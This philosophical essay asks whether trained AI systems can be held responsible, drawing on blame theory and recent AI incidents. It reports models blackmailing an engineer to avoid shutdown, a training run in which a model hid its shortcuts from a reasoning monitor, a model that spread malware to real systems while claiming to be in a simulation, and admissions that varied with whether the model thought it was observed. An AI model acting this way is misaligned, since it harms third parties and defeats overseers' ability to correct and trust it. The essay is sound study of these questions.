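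Their reason for not blaming dogs and toddlers is less convincing. They say that Tesber could easily have had a desire not to kill, because a programmer could have given it that desire, whereas a dog could not have had one. But it would be odd if a taxi were less to blame for killing someone because its software was harder to change.

Sripada's argument is therefore most plausible if "truly responsible" means responsible in the sense of basic desert. Even then, the agent's inability to act against its ends can't be the only reason to excuse it. Chuck, who enjoys killing, may be just as unable to act against his values, but many people blame him because he freely set out to get rid of his misgivings. If that is the difference between them, the reinforcement learning agent is excused because it never chose its reward function, and the argument again depends on the regress Sripada hoped to do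 without.

### Whether language models are the authors of what they write

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, objects to holding language models responsible for a different reason, which is that a model is not the author of what it writes. Responsible agents commit themselves to things. When Martin promised to check the budget, he understood what he was taking on, and afterwards he could see that he had failed. Keshet thinks this requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. A thermometer's reading of 22°C informs people about the temperature but means nothing to the thermometer, and if the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks the same is true of language models.

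At each step, a language model calculates the probability of each possible next word, and a program picks one, often partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A model may write that people ought to keep their promises and later defend breaking them. In Keshet's view, it has no capacity to reconcile the two positions or to treat either as binding.

Keshet is right that random selection does not amount to choice, and Hobart and Sripada would agree. But Keshet's account of training covers only the first stage, in which models learn to predict the next word of existing text and do not sample their own outputs. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and the training program adjusts it according to how well they score. This is more like learning from the results of one's own actions than Keshet's description suggests, though it doesn't make the model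 an author.

Keshet also argues that language models fail even a compatibilist's test, because statistical correlations, not reasons, govern their outputs. But a process can be statistical and still respond to reasons, as Nora's arithmetical rule did. To test whether a model does, we would have to change the reasons and see whether its answers changed in the right way. We would also want to know what produced the change, but *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* points out that it is unclear how to identify the mechanisms behind an AI system's actions or tell whether they are sensitive to reasons. This uncertainty gives us equal reason to doubt Keshet's flat denial and any confident claim that today's models do respond to reasons.

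*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) reports another argument about authorship, based on Hannah Arendt's account of responsibility and P. F. Strawson's reactive attitudes. According to this argument, authorship requires accountability, and language models can have neither because they lack moral agency. Someone who thinks models might be accountable will not grant that they lack moral agency, so that premise needs separate support.

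Keshet's best point is about promises. If nothing connects what a model promises on Monday with what it does on Thursday, Ruth has nobody to reproach on Friday. But that would be a defect of a particular system, and developers might be able to correct it with better memory or further training, even if the system still wrote by predicting one word after another.

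## What holding a trained AI system responsible would involve

Suppose Ruth gives Martin's job to an AI assistant. She asks it to check the next budget, and it reports that the totals agree, although it never added up the figures. She can tell the assistant that this was unacceptable, complain to the company that trained it, or demand compensation from the firm that sold it to her. Any of these might make such a report less likely in future, but only the first resembles what she did to Martin.

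### Reproach, retraining and fines

When Ruth criticises the assistant, her words become part of the text it uses to calculate its next answer. It may apologise, add up the columns and take more care for the rest of the conversation. But her criticism doesn't normally change the numbers that training adjusted, so unless the product saves a note of the exchange, the next conversation will start as if she had never complained. In Nora's terms, Ruth has given the assistant information without changing w.

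Retraining does change the numbers, so its effects last. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, describe two ways blame could lead to retraining. People could review complaints and alter the system's priorities when they found the complaints fair. Or the system could learn from complaints by itself, after training on a large enough database of blame. They think a well-designed system might even learn from blame more reliably than people do, because it would not suffer from weakness of will or respond by blaming somebody else. Schlick would have approved of changing motives so directly. But unlike Ruth, who told Martin what he had done and waited for his answer, a training program adjusts a network without waiting for its agreement.

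Fines and damages influence people by giving developers a reason to test a system more thoroughly and operators, the firms that put it to use, a reason to supervise it. In a passage that Altehenger and Menges quote from *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List suggests backing AI systems with assets, guarantees or insurance, so that a system or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation. This would help Ruth get her money. But losing money would matter to the assistant only if training had made it care about money. Otherwise the fine would influence only the people who had to refill the fund.

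### Whether a system can take correction as a reason

McGeer thinks people become responsible partly through correction, which raises the question of whether AI systems could too. *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, by Kasirzadeh and McGeer, begins with a chess program that follows rules its programmers wrote. The program never adapts, even if an opponent keeps beating it with the same strategy, so its ability is more like the fragility of a glass than a skill. A reinforcement learning system acquires its abilities by acting and adjusting to the results, which is closer to how people practice a skill.

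Unlike a human learner, a trained AI system keeps its abilities without practice, and engineers can copy everything it has learned into another system at once. It may also fail in situations that would not trouble a person, because it relied on some feature of its training data that nobody noticed. Kasirzadeh and McGeer therefore put its abilities in a separate category from human habits and human skills.

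A skilled person who is corrected can come to understand why she went wrong and apply that understanding in a new situation. Kasirzadeh and McGeer argue that if future learning systems could do the same, they would be responsible in a basic sense. Such systems would govern their conduct by an understanding of how they ought to act, and could explain it to others. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave open whether any system can do this. A system that drops a losing strategy may understand why the strategy loses, or may only be following its rewards. They find it plausible that the difference is one of degree.

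Moral responsibility would also require sensitivity to moral reasons. Perhaps correcting a system's moral failures could produce this sensitivity, just as other feedback improves its play at chess. Or perhaps people learn to care about one another only because they have feelings that machines lack. Kasirzadeh and McGeer leave this question open too, but they suggest that we may want wrongdoers to feel bad because this makes the harm they did matter to them. If developers could make harm matter to a system without any pain, we might drop this part of blame and still achieve its purpose.

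That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the objection McGeer would have to the clinic that could give Owen Leah's concern for others, since the clinic was painless too. Retraining seems more like the clinic's treatment than like the arguments Leah's father had with her. Ryle's remark that a skilled agent is still learning raises another difficulty, because a model whose numbers are fixed learns only within a conversation. We could say that the learner is the model together with the people who read complaints and retrain it. That combination responds to criticism, but it includes people we can already hold responsible.

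### Blaming a machine for other people's benefit

Much of Altehenger and Menges's case for blaming AI systems does not depend on the systems learning anything. They imagine a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who blame the car can stand up for themselves, show which norms they accept and start a discussion about how cars should drive. People discuss the wrongs of dead slaveholders for similar reasons, although the slaveholders can't reply. Blame can also change a relationship, as when a household stops relying on an AI butler that neglects the staff plan to look for bargains online.

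In their view, these benefits give us some reason to blame AI systems, though other reasons may outweigh it. They doubt retribution has any value, and they exclude it here because blame probably couldn't hurt present or near-future systems. They also use this point to answer the objection that blaming a system that isn't responsible would be unfair. Blaming someone who isn't blameworthy is usually unfair because it harms him. If blame doesn't harm the car, it isn't unfair in that way, and it might be justified even if the car isn't responsible.

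This is a reasonable defence of shouting at a car, but it does not show that the car is accountable, and they don't claim that it does. The pedestrians could get most of the same benefits by blaming the manufacturer, which can also do something about the car. And a household would stop relying on an unreliable oven without holding the oven responsible.

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, argues that robots able to follow moral rules reliably would be responsible, because our practices demand no more of people. In one example, a man breaks a promise to help a friend move because he wants to watch the end of a match. This would have been wrong even if the friend had never minded, but the friend's resentment adds another reason to keep promises, which is to avoid disapproval. Because we can't see other people's motives, we reward behaviour that looks right, whatever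 the motive. Holding people responsible therefore requires only that they be sensitive to sanctions, and a robot could do without even that if its designers made it follow the rules some other way.

The games in Zurich suggested that Gogoshin may be right about what blame usually achieves, but people ask for more than good behaviour. If Martin had spent Thursday evening in hospital with his daughter, Ruth would have dropped her complaint, even though the budget would have been just as wrong. We can also learn about someone's motives from what he does when he thinks nobody will find out. Gogoshin's standard is least useful for the robots we would most want to blame, because on this view anyone who constantly breaks moral rules lacks the capacity that makes people responsible.

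List sets a higher standard. As Gogoshin summarises it, a responsible system must be able to make moral judgements about its options and respond to those judgements correctly, get the information it needs to do so, and control which option it takes. Companies can meet the first condition through ethics committees and compliance departments, and List sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet all three. Whether a trained system meets them depends partly on what it learned in training.

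### Values or compliance

In tests published in 2025, researchers gave language models a goal and an unethical way of pursuing it. In one fictional scenario, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for ways to prevent this in Anthropic's Claude models. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and did not give in, but its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

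Training can also work when it looks nothing like the test. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faced a dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on these worked as well as training on a set 28 times larger in which the model itself faced a temptation to misbehave. The reasons again seemed to matter. The rate of misbehaviour was 19% without the final step of preparing the advice, in which a model rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

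By contrast, the developers trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on close imitations of the test. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than some later models in situations very unlike it. Similarly, if Leah's father had only taken away her phone, she might have learned little more than not to lie about school trips.

The result does not prove that the better-trained models act for the reasons they give. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without internalising it. Lindsey (2026), a member of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, meant to give models good aims, "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

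A training run at Google became an accidental experiment in punishment. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for shortcuts, or ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words about shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which training had no access to the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant.

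This was a small run, separate from any released model. The model need not have meant to hide anything, since the penalty may only have made certain words less likely. But Owen's parents did something similar when they mocked him for confessing. If admitting a fault is punished more harshly than committing it, both people and models may stop admitting their faults.

Reinforcement learning is the part of training most like reward and punishment, but it may not be the source of a model's better traits. In an informal research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models seemed to come from the other stages, in which a model learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. The researchers do not assume this holds for other models. If it does, a theory of how blame shapes people may explain little about how a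 model gets its values, and much of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the examples.

### A model that attacked a real company

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. In the most serious one, the company asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left it connected. The model published malicious software in a public library of code that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

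The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation, but it later concluded that the model had read the evidence in whatever way allowed it to carry on. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers restarted the original run from various points with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

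Smart would have called this bad behaviour and asked how to prevent more of it. Scolding the model after the test would achieve nothing, but retraining it might help. When Anthropic recreated part of the incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Smart would also have reproached the people who set up the test, since they are easier to influence that way than the model is.

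P. F. Strawson would have asked whether the attack showed ill will or indifference. If the model took the internet for a simulation, it has the same kind of excuse as Irene when the supplier mislabelled the morphine. Anthropic's later findings make the case more like the one in which the bottle looked odd and she didn't bother to check. Strawson would probably still have exempted the model and taken the objective attitude towards it, as its developers do, because it takes no part in ordinary human relationships. The owners of the database could still resent Anthropic.

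For Jefferson, the model is responsible only if others can develop its moral agency by holding it responsible. In another of the incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so it responded to at least one relevant reason. But an agent can care about permission without caring about harm, as an obedient employee might. On this evidence, Jefferson could at most hold such a model slightly responsible, as she does a small child.

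McGeer might look at how the models answered criticism. A research model that Anthropic uses internally broke into other people's accounts, stopped when it realised the accounts were real, and admitted under questioning that its reasoning had been biased. That seems promising, but when researchers reran the incident, the model usually continued the attack. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers and was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see them. McGeer would hope that more conversations of this kind would build the missing skill in a teenager, but a model's admission doesn't change how it handles its next task unless the developers train it on what they have learned.

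A sceptic such as Pereboom would say that the model did not deserve to suffer, and that a human hacker would not either. He could still favour restraining the model by the least restrictive means that would protect people. Anthropic believes that cutting the tests off from the internet, as intended, would have prevented the incidents. But it also wants its models to behave well when such barriers fail, which requires changing the models themselves.

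### Copies and successors

Martin is one man who broke a promise, but a model may have thousands of copies running at once. If one copy attacks a company, the others have done nothing, yet they share the weights that led to the attack. Retraining the model for future use resembles the teacher's decision to hold the whole class responsible for the mess. If retraining is only meant to prevent further attacks, it doesn't matter that the other copies did nothing, because all the copies are equally likely to need it. But if retraining is meant as punishment, their innocence is a serious objection, because we wouldn't punish Martin's identical twin for what he would have done in Martin's place.

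If a developer withdraws a model and releases a better one, the offender is gone before anyone has held it to account. An influence theorist can accept this because the successor behaves better. A believer in basic desert has to say which system deserved the blame, and can't transfer it to the successor any more than to a new employee who replaces a dishonest one.

Threatening to replace a model as a punishment might also be unwise. In the fictional scenario that Kutasov and colleagues studied, some models resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down.

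### Responsibility gaps and the developers

Many philosophers worry that AI will cause harms for which nobody is responsible. Kasirzadeh and McGeer say a responsibility gap arises when a system makes a choice for which we would normally hold a person responsible, but the system is not fit to be held responsible and no human is connected closely enough to the choice to be responsible for it. One response is to keep such systems out of dangerous work, just as we don't let small children drive. Another is strict liability, under which developers or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault.

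Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, doubts that these gaps are new or that AI causes them. If sceptics are right, nobody has basic desert responsibility for ordinary crimes either, yet we still compensate victims and prevent harm. Gogoshin thinks we should worry more about the people and agendas behind AI than about how opaque the systems are. That seems right about the security tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured, the models were deliberately running without their usual safeguards, and the instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack. The gap here is small because someone decided each of these things or should have checked them.

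Blaming the model could distract attention from these people. Altehenger and Menges accept this as a reason against blaming AI systems in some cases. But they reply that sometimes no human is at fault, and that sometimes a bystander needs to show solidarity with a victim on the spot, when the real culprit isn't there. Neither reply helps much when a company assesses its own model. The company has an obvious interest in attributing an accident to a flaw in the model's reasoning, even if its assessment is honest, so it is good that Anthropic agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

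Penalties on companies can go wrong too. A small fixed fine might seem like the price of an accident, as the fine for late parents perhaps did in Haifa. Fining companies only for the incidents they report would repeat Google's mistake with its model's reasoning. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work, and it found the fourth later. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious. A company that expected a fine for each incident it found would have had less reason to search. A better rule would penalise failing to search or report more heavily than the accident itself.

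### Whether retraining could wrong the system

If an AI system has no interests, retraining it doesn't wrong it, just as repairing a clock doesn't wrong the clock. Altehenger and Menges think that present systems probably lack conscious experience, but they don't claim that AI systems lack moral status. According to Gogoshin, List holds that AI systems feasible today lack the consciousness that would give them moral significance of their own. This is compatible with his view that some could be responsible, since a company can be responsible without feeling anything. Being able to suffer doesn't make something responsible either, since babies can suffer but aren't responsible for anything. So evidence that a system responds to moral reasons would not by itself show that retraining could harm it.

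But if some future system did have interests, including an interest in keeping its values, retraining it might resemble what the psychologists did to Sweet Sally, who went to bed kind and woke up wanting to kill her neighbour. One large difference is that developers would presumably be making the system kinder. But the clinic would have made Owen kinder too, and that did not remove the objection to treating him without his consent. Training on reasons, as Kutasov and colleagues did, is not enough to answer the objection either, because the training program adjusts the model to produce those reasons whether or not it would have accepted them in an argument.

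The quarantine model suggests that developers should hesitate to change a dangerous system's values if isolating it or withdrawing one of its tools would be enough to protect people. If those measures would not be enough, other people's right to protection could justify retraining the system, even if it had done nothing to deserve it. It would also seem decent to explain the change to the system and ask whether it objected. But developers could have trained it to welcome retraining, in which case its agreement would be poor evidence that they were not wronging it.
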